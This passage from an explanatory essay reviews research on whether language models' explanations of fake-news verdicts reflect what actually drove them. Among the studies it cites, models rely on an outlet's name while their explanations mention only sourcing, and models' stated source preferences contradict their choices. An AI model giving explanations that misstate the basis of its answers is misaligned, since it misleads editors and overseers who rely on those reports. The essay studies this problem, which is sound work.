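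The explanation in this example has two faults, which Luo (2026) names in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. It is unsound because it cites something that didn't influence the answer, and incomplete because it leaves out something that did. Removing the words a model cites can reveal only unsoundness, because finding an omission requires changing something the model didn't mention. Luo's method improved faithfulness on two datasets without retraining the models.

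Longer explanations have more steps that can go wrong. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) had large models write step-by-step reasons for calling fact-checked claims real or fake. They then removed one step at a time and measured how strongly the remaining steps supported the verdict. Even when the verdict was correct, removing a step increased that support in about 43% of cases.

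That result is less damaging than it sounds, because most steps had an effect close to zero, and about half would be negative if the effects were pure noise. The team also found that the best four steps were enough in only about 13% of cases, but its criterion is very strict. As printed, the formula requires the selected steps to support the verdict slightly more than the complete explanation does. A smaller model apparently did the scoring, so the experiment shows how well the text supports the verdict for another model, but not whether the model that wrote the steps depended on them.

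### Does the verdict follow the article or the outlet's name?

A model's explanation could easily omit the influence of the outlet's name. To test for this, a researcher can show the model the same article under several outlet names, including an invented one, and compare the verdicts. If the verdict changes with the name while the explanation mentions only the article's tone and sourcing, the explanation is incomplete.

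In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) ran the name swap on models that read images. They made screenshots of six news articles under the names of eight outlets, from *The New York Times* to the *National Enquirer*, and measured the log-odds that a model would answer "yes" when asked about credibility. One experiment used two versions of each article with the same facts, one well sourced and the other with anonymous sources and sensational framing. The results for their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were as follows.

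| | Well-sourced version | Poorly sourced version |
|---|---|---|
| Four outlets with good reputations | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Four outlets with poor reputations | −1.00 | −4.21 |

A poorly sourced article from a reputable outlet had an 83% chance of a "yes", compared with 27% for a well-sourced article from a disreputable one. By Liao and Cao's measure, the outlet's name mattered about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing. When asked separately whether the article cited named sources, the model gave answers that depended on the text and hardly on the outlet, so it could still recognize good sourcing. The outlet's name mattered more than the sourcing in five of the seven models they tested.

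But the main question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and the outlet's name is a good basis for the answer. The effect went in the same direction under five wordings, but asking whether the article's claims are true would be a fairer test of whether the name overrides the text. The reputable outlets also appeared in a broadsheet layout and the others in a tabloid one, although layout alone had little effect on this model.

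Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found that text-only models preferred particular outlets. They gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlet labels and asked which had higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally had stronger preferences. Since the stories were equivalent, a model forced to choose had little basis for its choice except the label. A second experiment, with real articles from the news aggregator AllSides, is therefore better evidence that labels can outweigh content. The outlet again largely determined which story the models selected.

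Khan and colleagues also asked the models directly which outlets they preferred, and the answers often didn't match their choices. GPT-4.1-Mini's answers seemed to favour news sources with fewer social media followers, but it tended to choose stories from sources with more. This mismatch shows that a model's self-explanations about news can be wrong, although it concerns the model's general preferences, not its reasons for a particular verdict.

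It isn't clear whether instructions can stop an outlet's name from influencing a model's verdict. Liao and Cao reduced the name's effect by 89% with a sentence telling their model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet. Khan and colleagues tried similar instructions, which largely failed. Deleting the name is more reliable, but a model may still recognize a well-known article or a distinctive house style.

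Labels that describe an author have produced mixed results. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models agreed less with the same statements when a label attributed them to a Chinese person. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the logic of news comments about the same whether they were labelled as written by a human or an AI. The 505 people in the study were more forgiving of bad arguments labelled as human-written. These newer models may be more resistant to labels in general, but "human" and "AI" carry much less information about accuracy than "Reuters" does.

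Using an outlet's reputation isn't necessarily a mistake. In Liao and Cao's experiment, the model's ranking of the eight outlets correlated closely with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings (0.88). But an editor who reads an explanation about sourcing will think the model has assessed the article.

### When a model looks for evidence first

Some systems search for documents before they judge a claim and cite them as reasons. In principle, this avoids relying on topic. A true and a false report about the same police shooting share a topic and perhaps a style, but a court record may support one and contradict the other. The editor can also open the record and check it, which isn't possible with a word list.

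The system still has to select which documents to rely on. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting versions of a fact about a fictional person, place or organization, each attributed to an invented source. Because the subjects were fictional, any consistent preference had to come from the source. Most of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference, so a model might favour a false story because many websites had copied it.

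The models' stated preferences again did not always match their choices. Schuster and colleagues asked the models which of two kinds of source was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had acted on.

Sometimes there is little evidence to find. *MEDIAREF* (2026) describes models that write background checks on news outlets using a store of documents. When they found nothing useful about a local paper, one wrote that the paper, like many local newspapers, tried to be balanced but might have leanings that weren't obvious. Readers could easily mistake that sentence for a finding, though it would fit almost any outlet.

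Gaps in the evidence could make a model's verdicts depend on topic again. Many outlets cover a national election, but perhaps only one reports a local burglary. A model that treats a lack of confirmation as a sign that a story is false would flag local crime stories more often, even though its explanations would mention only missing evidence. Wang and colleagues found a related bias in models that write long chains of checks. These models called more claims fake, apparently because a single failed check was often enough for that verdict.

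A model's explanation can look good even when its evidence is poor. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) altered the documents given to fact-checking models and had another language model score their explanations out of 25. In one set of scores, the average ranged from 19 for intact English evidence to 7.85 for Romanian evidence with heavy misleading edits. The scores often fell less than the models' accuracy did, so some wrong verdicts probably came with explanations that still seemed good. According to the paper, the scoring model may also have missed subtle flaws in reasoning.

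A cited document needs the same kind of test as a named word. A researcher can remove the document, or replace it with one that contradicts it, and check whether the verdict changes more than when they do the same to an irrelevant document. Changing only the name of the document's source would show whether the model relied on the document's content or on its publisher.
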